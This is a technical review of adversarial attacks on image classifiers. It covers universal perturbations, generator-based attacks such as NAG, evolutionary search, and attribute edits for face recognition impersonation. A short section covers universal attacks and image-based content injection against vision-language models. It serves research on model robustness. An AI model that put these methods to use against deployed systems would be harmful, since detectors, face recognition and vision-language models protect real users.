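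The earlier methods LTP and BIA train a generator to disturb a whole middle layer of a known model. Their attacks transfer well, but the generator often produces the same pattern whatever the image. *NAT* (2025) trains each generator to disrupt a single neuron in that layer, so that generators aimed at different neurons learn different patterns. With just one such generator, transfer improved by over 14% when the target was a different model, and by 4% when the target also worked on a different kind of image.

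Such results may overstate the danger to a real system. According to *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025), most evaluations of transfer assume the attacker knows the target's training data and its list of labels. The experiments with NODE-AdvGAN have this weakness, since all six classifiers had learned the same ten CIFAR-10 classes. An attacker also cannot tell from average rates which images will work. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici, who found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular adversarial example would fool an unseen model.

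*Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (2026) tests another kind of transfer. Its reusable attack, Tricker, alters computer-generated images so that detectors fail to recognise them as synthetic. In one experiment, Tricker trained on images from every available image generator except one, and was then tested on images from the one left out. It often succeeded, though one detector remained robust on images from BigGAN. Tricker faced the same detector in training and testing, so the experiment doesn't show whether it can fool an unfamiliar one.

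*Latent Transfer Attack* returns to optimising each attack separately instead of generating it in a single pass. It does this in the latent space of a pretrained generative model, on the grounds that the structure of this space favours changes that transfer between architectures.

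## Generators of universal perturbations

AdvGAN needs each image as input to generate noise for it. An attacker who wants to alter images that don't exist yet, such as frames a camera will record tomorrow, could instead use a universal perturbation, a single noise pattern that the attacker computes in advance and adds to every image.

### One noise pattern for most images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that such patterns exist for the leading ImageNet classifiers of the time. For a target model $f$, they look for noise $v$ that satisfies

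$$\|v\|_p\le\epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_x\big[f(x+v)\neq f(x)\big]\ge 1-\delta.$$

The first condition is the perturbation budget. The second requires the predicted label to change on at least a share $1-\delta$ of images. This share, called the fooling rate, does not depend on the true label. Because the rate is chosen, "universal" has no fixed threshold. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) points out that the name should strictly include both the chosen rate and the budget.

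The algorithm starts with $v=0$ and goes through a set of training images one at a time. If the current pattern already changes the model's answer on image $x_i$, the algorithm moves on. If not, it finds the smallest extra push that would change the answer,

$$\Delta v_i=\arg\min_r\|r\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x_i+v+r)\neq f(x_i),$$

adds it to $v$, and shrinks the result back to the budget if necessary. A push that helps with one image can undo the effect on an earlier one, so the algorithm makes several passes and stops when the fooling rate on the training images is high enough.

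Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed universal perturbations from 10,000 training images, ten from each ImageNet class, and tested them on 50,000 others. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, fooling rates ranged from 77.8% for VGG-19 to 93.7% for VGG-F, a smaller network. On CaffeNet, another small network, a universal perturbation with an $L_2$ norm of 2,000 fooled about 85% of images, while random noise of the same size fooled 10%.

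Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute universal perturbations to a classifier having similar weaknesses around different images. Near each image, the shortest push across the decision boundary points in a particular direction. If these directions were unrelated, the best universal pattern would have to be about as large as random noise that fools the model, which is roughly ten times the budget. They collected the directions for many images and found that a small number of dimensions captured most of them. A random pattern built from the 100 main directions fooled nearly 38% of new images. This shared structure also explains why the algorithm needs so little data. A pattern computed from 500 training images, fewer than one per class, still fooled more than 30% of unseen images on GoogLeNet.

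### Why train a generator?

Each run of the iterative algorithm produces one pattern. In *NAG*, Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues argue that a single pattern reveals little about the whole set of patterns that would fool a classifier, and that a varied supply would help researchers study the classifier and make it more robust. A generator can provide this variety by turning each latent code into a different pattern.

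They also argue that rerunning the iterative algorithm gives almost the same pattern each time. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had reported evidence against this. They shuffled the training images to produce five patterns for GoogLeNet, and the normalised inner product of any two was at most 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The patterns look alike because they share a kind of texture, but they barely overlap pixel by pixel, so whether the iterative method lacks variety depends on how one measures it.

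Three teams proposed generators of universal perturbations in preprints that appeared within four days of each other, according to *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (Hayes and Danezis, 2017).

### Universal adversarial networks

Hayes and Danezis call their generator a universal adversarial network. It takes a latent code of 100 random numbers and returns a noise pattern $v$. Training adds the pattern to images, passes them to the target model, and adjusts the generator to minimise

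$$\max\Big\{\log f(x+v)_{c}-\max_{i\neq c}\log f(x+v)_i,\;-\kappa\Big\}+\alpha\|v\|_p.$$

Here $c$ is the label that the model gives the original image, and $f(x+v)_i$ is the probability it gives to class $i$ after $v$ is added. The first term falls as the probability of some other class rises relative to that of $c$. With $\kappa=0$, the value used in the experiments, it stops falling once the label has changed. The second term favours small noise. Training also starts with the pattern scaled well below the budget and increases the scale whenever progress stalls.

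The results are *error rates*, the share of altered images that the target model gets wrong. An image that the model already misclassified counts towards the error rate even if the noise has no effect on it, but towards the fooling rate only if its label changes. The two rates can therefore differ by as much as the model's ordinary error rate. The VGG-19 network in the ImageNet experiments had an accuracy of 71.0%, so a blank pattern would have an error rate of 29% and a fooling rate of zero.

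Hayes and Danezis ran the iterative algorithm themselves, which allows a fair comparison of error rates on images not used in training.

| Target model | Generator, $L_\infty$ | Iterative, $L_\infty$ | Generator, $L_2$ | Iterative, $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 66.6% | 57.2% | 69.5% | 67.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | 85.1% | 76.0% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 75.0% | 67.9% | 75.9% | 76.7% |
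| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 84.6% | 82.3% | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 88.1% | 87.9% | 91.4% | 90.1% |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 77.1% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 77.1% |

The generator consistently does better than the iterative algorithm for the $L_\infty$ budget, though the margin on ImageNet is small. For the $L_2$ budget, the iterative algorithm does better on four of the six models, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that the generator is consistently better.

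In their appendix, Hayes and Danezis also compare their generator with the other two, but they use a different measure. They list an error rate of 84.6% on VGG-19 beside the other teams' fooling rates of 80.1% and 83.8%. Error rates are probably a few points higher than fooling rates. For the iterative algorithm on VGG-19, Hayes and Danezis measured an error rate of 82.3%, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had reported a fooling rate of 77.8%. The training data also differed, but a gap of this size is enough to cancel the generator's apparent lead.

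Targeted attacks use one pattern to try to push every image towards the same chosen label. On ImageNet, a pattern aimed at "golf ball" succeeded on 51.4% of images for VGG-19 and 73.4% for ResNet-152. Golf-ball texture was clearly visible in the noise.

### NAG

NAG, short for "network for adversary generation", turns a code of ten random numbers into a pattern. A final scaling step keeps every pixel change within 10. Codes of 50 or 100 numbers gave similar fooling rates but less visual variety.

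The loss has two parts. The fooling loss is

$$L_f=-\log(1-q'_c),$$

where $q'_c$ is the probability that the target model still gives to its original label $c$ after the attack. The loss is very large when the model remains certain of that label and close to zero when it has abandoned it.

A single effective pattern would be enough to satisfy the fooling loss, so a second loss rewards variety. In each training step, the generator produces a batch of patterns $v_1,\dots,v_B$ and adds one to each image. It then shuffles the patterns and adds them to the same images again, so that every image appears with two different patterns. The diversity loss is

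$$L_d=-\sum_{n=1}^{B} d\big(f(x_n+v_n),\,f(x_n+v_{n'})\big),$$

where $v_{n'}$ is the second pattern for image $x_n$, and $d$ is the cosine distance between the two sets of class probabilities. Training minimises $L_f+\lambda L_d$, with $\lambda=1$.

Mopuri and colleagues trained a generator for each of seven ImageNet classifiers and tested every generator on all seven. They report a mean fooling rate of 65.68% for their method, NAG, compared with 57.66% for the iterative algorithm. NAG's mean covers 49 pairs of networks, while the iterative algorithm's covers only 36 because it had no figures for ResNet-50. On the 36 shared pairs, NAG's mean is about 66.9%, so its lead is slightly larger than reported.

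Most of the generator's lead over the iterative algorithm comes from transfer to other networks. When the generator attacks the network it trained against, its mean is 88.3%, compared with 84.3% for the iterative algorithm. When it attacks a different network, its mean is 62.6%, compared with 52.3% for the iterative algorithm.

NAG needs many training images to reach these rates. Against ResNet-152, its fooling rate was 61.5% with 1,000 images, 87.2% with 10,000 and 91.2% with 50,000.

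### Generative adversarial perturbations

*Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) describes a generator that transforms a fixed array of random values, the same size as the image, into a noise pattern. The generator receives the same array at every training step, so once trained it yields one universal perturbation. A different array could in principle give another.

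If $\mathcal{H}$ is the cross-entropy between the model's output and the true label $y$, the loss for an untargeted attack is

$$-\log\mathcal{H}\big(f(x+v),\,y\big).$$

The cross-entropy is already large for images that the model badly misclassifies, and because of the logarithm, increasing it further changes the loss little. Training therefore concentrates on images that the model still classifies correctly.

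With the $L_2$ budget of 2,000, the generator's fooling rates were 93.9% on VGG-16 and 94.9% on VGG-19, compared with 90.3% and 84.5% for the iterative algorithm. On ResNet-152 the generator did worse, at 79.5% against 88.5%. With the $L_\infty$ budget of 10, its advantage on the two VGG networks was between two and five percentage points. Poursaeed and colleagues also report 82.7% against 78.9% on "Inception", but the generator's figure is for Inception-v3 and the iterative algorithm's is for Inception-v1, an older network also known as GoogLeNet.

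In targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with the $L_\infty$ budget, universal patterns for ten randomly chosen labels succeeded on 52.0% of images on average, compared with 89.1% for a generator that takes each image as input. Using the image did not always help in untargeted attacks. It raised the fooling rate from 82.7% to 98.3% on Inception-v3 but lowered it from 83.7% to 80.8% on VGG-16. The drop on VGG-16 must reflect imperfect training, since a generator that takes the image as input could still produce the same pattern for every image.

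Poursaeed and colleagues also attacked a segmentation model, which labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They tried to make it return the same false map for every scene. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 10, the model gave 92.1% of pixels the label in the false map, compared with 91.0% for an earlier iterative attack. The noise resembled the false map.

### Transfer between networks

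A pattern that works on most images and most networks would be useful to an attacker who knows nothing about the target. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called their patterns "doubly universal" because they worked across both images and networks. The pattern made for VGG-19 fooled every other tested network on more than 53% of images.

Hashemi, Bär and colleagues (2021), in *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models*, built on the generator of Poursaeed and colleagues to improve transfer. They compared the internal responses of several ImageNet classifiers and found them most alike in the first layer, so they added a loss term that favors noise that strongly activates that layer. The table shows fooling rates with the $L_\infty$ budget of 10. Hashemi and colleagues measured the rates for Poursaeed and colleagues' generator.

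| Made for → tested on | Iterative | NAG | Poursaeed and colleagues | Hashemi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 → VGG-19 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 79.1% | 86.7% |
| VGG-16 → ResNet-152 | 63.4% | 54.4% | 30.3% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-152 → VGG-16 | 47.0% | 52.2% | 70.5% | 86.2% |
| ResNet-152 → VGG-19 | 45.5% | 53.2% | 70.4% | 82.4% |

No method is best in every case. The generator of Hashemi and colleagues transfers very well from ResNet-152 but poorly from VGG-16 to ResNet-152, where the oldest method has the highest fooling rate. Transfer also depends on the set-up. In Poursaeed and colleagues' own experiments, which used the $L_2$ budget and a different generator architecture, noise made for ResNet-152 fooled VGG-16 on only 31.9% of images.

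Hashemi and colleagues also report a mean fooling rate of 93.36% on the networks their generators trained against, compared with 82.16% for Poursaeed and colleagues. The improvement of 12 to 14 points on the VGG networks is real. But the lower mean includes a figure of 82.7% that Hashemi and colleagues list under ResNet-152, although Poursaeed and colleagues measured it on Inception-v3.

The evidence for the first-layer term is also weaker than it appears from the averages. Adding the term raised the mean fooling rate in a tuning experiment from 84.7% to 91.3%, but most of the gain came from VGG-19, where the rate rose from 71.9% to 93.8%. On the other three networks, it rose by 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points. A single bad training run on VGG-19 without the term could produce the same average gain.

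Training against several networks at once is a more direct approach. Mopuri and colleagues trained one generator against four classifiers and tested it on three others, where its mean fooling rate was 76.4%. Generators trained against only one of the four reached between 60.2% and 71.3%. Using several networks does not always help, however. Hayes and Danezis trained a generator against three CIFAR-10 networks together, and it caused an error rate of 49.9% on VGG-19. A generator trained only against ResNet-101 caused a rate of 51.4%, even though VGG-19 was not used in its training.

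### Are these generators GANs?

These three attacks train only the generator, whereas a GAN also trains a discriminator. Mopuri and colleagues put the target model in the discriminator's place and freeze its weights. They describe their framework as inspired by GANs and count this difference as an advantage, because it replaces two conflicting objectives with "a single well behaved optimization". *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) nonetheless describes both NAG and the generator of Poursaeed and colleagues as uses of GANs in which the target model serves as the adversarial network.

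Unlike a discriminator, the frozen target model shows only whether the attack has worked. These losses have no term for realism, and only the perturbation budget keeps the noise faint. AdvGAN is closer to a true GAN because it keeps a discriminator alongside the target model. Poursaeed and colleagues got worse results when they added a discriminator's loss to their own.

Mopuri and colleagues say that their generator, NAG, captures the distribution of adversarial perturbations. An ideal GAN can capture the distribution of images because it has real examples to match, but NAG has no examples of universal perturbations. Its losses reward patterns that fool the classifier and lead it to different answers, and many different distributions would satisfy them equally well.

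Mopuri and colleagues moved in a straight line between two latent codes and found that the generated perturbations changed smoothly while the fooling rate stayed high. This shows that the generator has learned a continuous family of effective perturbations, though that family could still be a small part of all effective perturbations.

### What does the distribution buy?

Training a generator to produce many perturbations instead of one does not raise its success rate. Hayes and Danezis trained one version of their generator on a single fixed latent code and another on many codes. On CIFAR-10, the respective error rates were 66.1% and 66.6% for VGG-19, 85.9% and 85.1% for ResNet-101, and 76.0% and 75.0% for DenseNet. Hayes and Danezis present this as an advantage, because the generator can produce many patterns without becoming less effective. It also means that an attacker who needs only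 one pattern gains nothing from learning a distribution.

With a fixed code, the generator produces only one perturbation, which an attacker could optimise directly. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) did this in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, using several modern losses, 20,000 training images and an $L_\infty$ budget of 10. With a loss that lowers the model's confidence in its first answer, the directly optimised patterns had a mean fooling rate of 94.2% on VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50. This is higher than the iterative algorithm's rates on the VGG networks. Much of the early generators' advantage may therefore have come from better losses and training.

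More varied perturbations can make an attack less successful. Mopuri and colleagues varied the weight $\lambda$ of the diversity loss for a generator trained against ResNet-50. They measured diversity as the number of labels needed to cover 95% of the model's predictions after the attack.

| Weight of the diversity loss | Fooling rate | Labels covering 95% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.0% | 253 |
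| 1 | 86.6% | 315 |
| 10 | 76.3% | 348 |

The same measure gives 257 labels for NAG on VGG-F, compared with 173 for the iterative algorithm, whose patterns push most images towards a few dominant labels. But this measure favours NAG, because its diversity loss directly rewards different predictions, and it does not show how different the noise patterns are. Hayes and Danezis compared noise patterns from their own generator and found that their structural similarity rose during training but stayed below 0.8, so the patterns were distinct but related.

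A generator gives the attacker a choice of patterns. NAG's patterns for VGG-F fooled VGG-16 on 52.9% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 8.5 points over ten patterns. If the rates are roughly normally distributed, the best of ten would typically beat the average by about 13 points. An attacker who can test a few patterns on the target could exploit this spread, though it was smaller for most pairs of networks. A changing supply of patterns is also harder to recognise than one fixed pattern. Running the iterative algorithm several times would offer both benefits too, but would require a separate optimisation for each pattern.

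### When "universal" noise depends on the image

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Many*, use the word differently. Their "Universal Adversarial Augmenter" is a generator that takes an image $x$ and returns noise for that image,

$$v(x)=\operatorname{clip}\big(G(x),-\epsilon,\epsilon\big).$$

A one-pass generator like AdvGAN's produces this noise separately for each image, so the noise is not universal by the definition of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. It is intended for training more robust classifiers.

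"Universal" here means that the noise should work across classifiers. During training, the generator attacks a network with random weights, which are replaced at the start of every epoch (one pass through the training images). The generator cannot adapt to the quirks of one network, so it should learn noise that disturbs many. This goal is reasonable, but it covers only networks, whereas "doubly universal" noise works across both images and networks. The networks it attacks have also never been trained to classify anything, so fooling them is weak evidence that the noise would fool a trained one.

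In their survey, Weng and colleagues also use "universal" loosely, including generators that take the image as input because a trained generator works for any image. By that definition, AdvGAN would be universal too. This affects their main comparison, between directly optimised noise and generators, because the generators in it take each image as input. They conclude that generators transfer better, but this held only for noise made on ResNet-50, where the best mean fooling rates on other networks were 77.8% for generators and 71.3% for direct noise. For noise made on VGG-19, the best direct pattern did better, with 66.6% against 60.8%. Neither result shows how a generator that makes one pattern for all images would compare.

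In practice, image-specific and universal perturbations are less distinct than their definitions suggest. Poursaeed and colleagues noticed that their image-specific generator settled on simple patterns that could change the target model's answer on most images, although the patterns kept traces of each image. One could test this by adding the noise made for one image to many others. If the fooling rate barely dropped, the noise would be universal in effect, even though it was generated from a single image.

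### An evolutionary rival

All the methods so far need gradients from some network. Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, search for a universal perturbation by evolution, using only the target model's answers. A population of noise patterns exchanges and randomly changes pixel values over 64 generations. The score of a pattern $v$ is

$$\Gamma(v)-\lambda\max(0,\|v\|-\epsilon),$$

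where $\Gamma$ is the share of images misclassified, and the second term penalises noise above a limit $\epsilon$. The limit starts high and shrinks with each generation. The method scores patterns on 64 images at a time and replaces the images every four generations, so that the noise does not become specialised to one batch.

They ran the search on GoogLeNet and tested the result on two other networks as well. They report accuracy, not fooling rates.

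| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.8% | 40.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 30.9% |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 81.1% | 58.2% |

An earlier evolutionary attack lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy to 44.6%, but it took 1,408 generations and produced far more visible noise. Its average squared change to a pixel value was about 394, compared with less than 50 for the new method.

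The 2026 paper concludes that its method can outperform existing universal attacks, but it compares results only with the earlier evolutionary attack. Its accuracy figures allow a rough comparison with the others. On GoogLeNet, at least 29.2% of images must have changed from a right answer to a wrong one. After the attack, 59.4% of answers were wrong, and the fooling rate cannot be much above that if the noise rarely corrects a mistake. The iterative algorithm reached a fooling rate of 78.9% on GoogLeNet, and NAG reached 90.4%. The noise is of similar size. An $L_2$ norm of 2,000 corresponds to an average squared change of about 27 on a 224-by-224 image, and an $L_\infty$ budget of 10 allows up to 100.

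The evolutionary search also seems better at shrinking noise than at finding patterns that cause errors. In one illustration, the misclassification rate rose only from 51.6% in the first generation to 54.7% in the last, a difference of two images in a batch of 64, while the noise became much fainter. The method's main advantage is that it needs no gradients. The most surprising result is that noise evolved on another network lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 45 percentage points.

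### Universal noise against vision-language models

More recently, researchers have turned to vision-language models, which process images together with text. Some of these models judge whether a caption matches a picture, and others answer questions about a picture. Universal noise would be convenient against models that answer questions because the attacker may know neither the picture nor the question in advance.

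*Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) attacks both image and text inputs. The attacker uses a substitute model and dataset to learn one noise pattern for all images and a fixed word that replaces another word in each caption, so that the model matches pictures with the wrong text. The attack relies on transfer to reach the target model. This extends the "doubly universal" idea, since the attack should carry over to new images, models and tasks.

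*LAMP* (2026) attacks models that compare several images at once, for example to decide which of two pictures shows a more developed place. It reports a 70.23% success rate against one defended model. It cites *One Perturbation is Enough*, a conference paper on generating universal perturbations against vision-language models, so the idea of the 2017 generators has carried over to these newer targets.

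Success is harder to define when a model outputs a sentence rather than a label. A vision-language model can change its wording without changing its meaning, or give a wrong answer that the attacker did not want. *VisInject* (2026) therefore scores disruption, when the answer changes, separately from injection, when the attacker's chosen content appears in the answer. The distinction resembles that between a fooling rate and the success rate of a targeted attack. A high disruption rate does not necessarily mean that the attacker can control the answer. The released data contain 21 universal images and 6,615 pairs of responses. An AI model did the scoring, which was checked against 100 human-labelled pairs.

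## Facial-attribute edits that change a classifier's answer

Making a face look older or giving it glasses is a visible but unremarkable change. An attacker can search for an edit of this kind that makes a classifier answer wrongly, and may have only one number to adjust.

### Finding an attribute direction

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, found attribute directions in existing generators without retraining them. Their method, InterFaceGAN, assumes that a flat boundary in latent space separates the codes of faces with an attribute, such as glasses, from those of faces without it. To find the boundary, they generated 500,000 faces and scored each with an attribute classifier. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and used 70% of their codes to fit a linear support vector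 machine, which finds the flat boundary with the widest margin.

Let $n$ be the normal of this boundary, a vector of length 1 perpendicular to it. InterFaceGAN assumes that the attribute score $s$ of a generated face is proportional to the signed distance of its code from the boundary:

$$s(G(z))=\lambda\,n^\top z.$$

To edit the face, the attacker moves the code along the normal,

$$z_{\text{edit}}=z+\alpha n,$$

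which raises the score by $\lambda\alpha$. A negative $\alpha$ removes the attribute.

The boundaries correctly separated at least 95.6% of the held-out faces with extreme scores. Over all the generated faces, accuracy ranged from 75.3% for age to 90.3% for pose, so the flat boundary is less reliable for ambiguous faces. Shen and colleagues also found that faces moved more than 5 units from a boundary stopped looking like the same person. Fewer than one random code in a million lies that far from a given boundary.

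Some attributes are entangled. The cosine between two normals was 0.49 for age and gender, 0.38 for age and glasses, and 0.52 for gender and glasses, so making a face older also tended to make it look male. The likely source is the training photographs, in which older men wear glasses more often. To change attribute 1 without attribute 2, InterFaceGAN subtracts from the first normal its projection onto the second:

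$$n_1' = n_1-(n_1^\top n_2)\,n_2.$$

The new direction is perpendicular to $n_2$, so in the linear model it leaves the second score unchanged. It also reduces the change in the first attribute to $1-(n_1^\top n_2)^2$ of its original size, which is 0.76 for age with gender held fixed. To hold several attributes fixed, one subtracts the projection of $n_1$ onto the span of their normals.

In StyleGAN's space $\mathcal{W}$, projection fails to stop the age direction from adding glasses. The age direction is already almost perpendicular to the glasses direction, so there is almost nothing to subtract. Perpendicular directions therefore do not guarantee independent attributes, and an attacker who wants to edit only age still has to check the images for other changes.

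### Optimising only the attributes

Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, used generators built for editing. Such a generator $G(x,a)$ takes a photograph $x$ and a short vector $a$, with one number per attribute. The attack adjusts only $a$. If $i$ is the original label, it minimises

$$\max\Big(0,\; f(G(x,a))_i-\max_{t\neq i} f(G(x,a))_t\Big),$$

which reaches zero as soon as another label has the highest score. (The paper prints the two scores in the opposite order, which would make the loss zero before the attack began.) Each step edits the photograph, classifies the result, and follows the gradient back through the target model and the generator to $a$. The attack is therefore white-box.

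One of the generators, the Fader Network, trains its encoder to hide the attributes from a discriminator, so the decoder has to take them from $a$. The other, AttGAN, uses a classifier to check that the edited face has the requested attributes. Joshi and colleagues also chained several single-attribute Fader Networks.

The target model labelled celebrity faces as male or female. A control procedure tried ten random settings of the attributes for each photograph and kept the one with the highest loss. The table shows the model's accuracy on 500 test photographs after each procedure, so lower figures mean stronger attacks.

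| Generator | Attributes | Optimised edit | Worst of ten random edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fader, single | glasses | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Fader, single | age | 35.0% | 96.0% |
| Fader, single | nose shape | 14.0% | 90.0% |
| Fader, joint | glasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3.0% | 89.0% |
| Fader, joint | age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1.0% | 81.0% |
| Fader, joint | glasses, age, smile | 3.0% | 87.0% |
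| Fader, chained | glasses, age, nose shape | 18.0% | 55.6% |
| Fader, chained | age, nose shape, eye shape | 20.0% | 93.0% |
| AttGAN | glasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| AttGAN | the same five and eyebrows | 39.4% | 40.4% |

With Fader Networks, random edits left most of the classifier's answers unchanged, while optimised edits to three attributes at once fooled it almost every time. Optimisation showed no such advantage with AttGAN. With five attributes, ten random edits were far more effective than the optimised attack, so the gradient search missed successful edits that existed. With six attributes, the two methods were about equally effective.

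Joshi and colleagues conclude that editing more attributes makes the attack more effective. The results for joint Fader Networks support this, but chaining edits to glasses, age and nose shape worked slightly less well than editing nose shape alone. An effective search over all three attributes should do at least as well as a search over one, though some of the difference may come from passing the image through three generators. A second experiment, on an age classifier, showed the same general pattern. Single-attribute edits lowered accuracy to between 48% and 70%, and joint edits to three attributes lowered it to between 7% and 28%. The corresponding random edits left it between 84% and 93%.

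The comparison with pixel attacks is much less informative. The best attribute attack left the gender classifier with 1% accuracy, compared with 26.2% for projected gradient descent, 91.6% for the fast gradient sign method and 0% for an attack by Carlini and Wagner. To make the comparison fair, Joshi and colleagues gave the pixel attacks a budget equal to the largest pixel change in their own attack, 1.74. But pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so this budget covers 87% of the range, enough that an attacker could paint something close to another person's face over the photograph. Projected gradient descent still failed on about a quarter of the images, most likely because it was poorly tuned.

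### A bound for a simpler attack

Joshi and colleagues also analyse how success depends on the number of attributes, in a case much simpler than a face classifier. The data form two Gaussian clouds with means $\theta$ and $-\theta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A linear classifier decides between them by the sign of $w^\top x$, where $w$ has length 1. The attacker can add any combination of $k$ fixed, mutually perpendicular patterns, the columns of a matrix $U$, as long as no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. The probability $\beta$ that some allowed change causes an error then satisfies

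$$\beta\le\exp\left(-\frac{\big(w^\top\theta-k\,C\,M\,\epsilon\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

provided that $w^\top\theta\ge kCM\epsilon$. $M$ is the largest overlap between $w$ and any one pattern. $C$ is a norm of $U$ that limits how much of each pattern fits within the pixel budget.

The bound weakens as $k$ grows, which fits the idea that more attributes mean more danger, but the explicit factor $k$ comes from a loose step in the proof. The proof shows that the absolute amounts of the $k$ patterns add up to at most $C\epsilon$, which alone limits the change in the classifier's score to $CM\epsilon$. The number of attributes still matters, because $C$ and $M$ can grow as the attacker adds patterns.

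Joshi and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier bound that depends on the number of pixels, but $C$ can also depend on that number. For a single pattern that changes every pixel equally, $C$ is the square root of the number of pixel values, about 443 for a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels. An upper limit on the error rate cannot prove that adversarial examples exist, although the abstract says that the bounds demonstrate this. Their experiment with a small network on images of 10 by 10 pixels gives more direct evidence, since the network's accuracy fell as the attacker could adjust more patterns, up to 50.

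### SemanticAdv

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *SemanticAdv*, begin with a photograph and an ordinary edit of it, then blend the two inside the generator. The generator is StarGAN, whose encoder turns a photograph and its attributes into an array of features and whose decoder turns the features into an image. If $c$ lists the original attributes and $c'$ the edited ones, the adversarial image is

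$$x^*=G_{\text{dec}}\big(\beta\odot G_{\text{enc}}(x,c)+(1-\beta)\odot G_{\text{enc}}(x,c')\big).$$

Here $\beta$ is an array of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each feature, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The decoder reconstructs the original face when every entry is 1 and produces the ordinary edit when every entry is 0. The attack searches for a mixture that fools the target model, and it penalizes differences between neighbouring entries of $\beta$ to keep the image smooth.

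The target models compare two photographs and accept them as the same person if the distance $\Phi$ between their representations is below a threshold $\kappa$. The attack tries to impersonate a chosen stranger, so its fooling loss is

$$\max\{\kappa,\;\Phi(x^*,x^{\text{tgt}})\},$$

where $x^{\text{tgt}}$ is the stranger's photograph. Qiu and colleagues tested 17 attributes on four models. When the threshold let one in 1,000 pairs of strangers match, the average success rate over the attributes ranged from 98.98% to 99.99%, depending on the model. With a stricter threshold of one in 10,000, it was between 76.6% and 95.6%.

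A simpler version, which blends the two lists of attributes using a single number to move all the features together, succeeded between 0.08% and 0.31% of the time. Changing a few attributes can flip the answer of a male-or-female classifier, which has only one boundary to cross, but it is very unlikely to get a face identified as a particular stranger.

The size of $\beta$ helps explain the difference in success. In a version of the attack for street scenes, $\beta$ contains 262,144 numbers (1,024 features at each of 16 by 16 positions), while the image has 196,608 pixel values. The edit sets the range within which each feature can move, but the attacker can still adjust at least as many numbers as in a pixel attack. SemanticAdv is therefore less similar to the attack of Joshi and colleagues than their shared use of attribute editing suggests.

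At the stricter threshold, edits that opened the mouth or arched the eyebrows succeeded less than half the time, while edits to skin tone or glasses succeeded more often. Qiu and colleagues infer that the models are more robust to changes in local shape than in colour. Alternatively, a small edit may leave the original and edited features so close together that the attack can change little by blending them.

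### When the edit changes the true label

The attributes edited in the AttGAN attack on the male-or-female classifier included a moustache. If people see the edited face as a man's, the classifier is right to answer "male". Joshi and colleagues counted every change of answer as a success and report no test with human judges, so some of their successes may be cases where the classifier answered correctly. Adding glasses is much less likely to cause this problem.

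In face recognition, the true label is the person's identity, and researchers don't agree on which edits preserve it. Nickabadi, Saeedi Fard and colleagues (2022), in *A comprehensive survey on semantic facial attribute editing using generative adversarial networks*, treat hair colour, nose shape and age as part of identity, but not smiles or glasses. Qiu and colleagues describe all 17 of their attributes as identity-preserving, although some of them change hair colour. Neither rule works in every case, because people recognise a friend who has dyed their hair but may not recognise a photo of a friend after a generator has aged the face by forty years.

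Asking people about each edited image removes the need for such a rule. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) did this in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, to measure bias in gender classifiers rather than to attack them. They generated faces with StyleGAN2 and fitted attribute boundaries much as InterFaceGAN does, but they used attribute labels from people because a classifier's biases would have affected the edit directions.

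To build a set of matched faces, researchers move a random latent code onto the boundary for an attribute such as hair length, then generate faces at evenly spaced points along the normal to that boundary. With two attributes, the points form a grid, such as five hair lengths by five skin tones. People then label every face in the grid again, and a classifier's answer counts as an error only when it differs from their label. If longer hair leads people to label a face as a woman, the correct answer changes too.

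A test on ordinary photographs suggested that the classifiers were biased by gender and skin colour, whereas this method's matched faces suggested bias by gender, hair length, age and facial hair. Hair length and skin colour were correlated in the photographs, which made their effects hard to separate.

### When an ordinary edit is enough

Some edits change a model's answer even though nobody chose them for that purpose. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, moved random latent codes along attribute directions and recorded how a smile classifier responded. For a step $d$, they measured the average change in its score,

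$$S=\mathbb{E}_z\big[f(G(z+d))-f(G(z))\big],$$

and counted changes from "smiling" to "not smiling" and the reverse separately, since the two would cancel out in an average. Edits to age, makeup, hair colour and stubble changed some answers although the mouth looked almost the same. The effect was larger for faces that the classifier had been unsure about.

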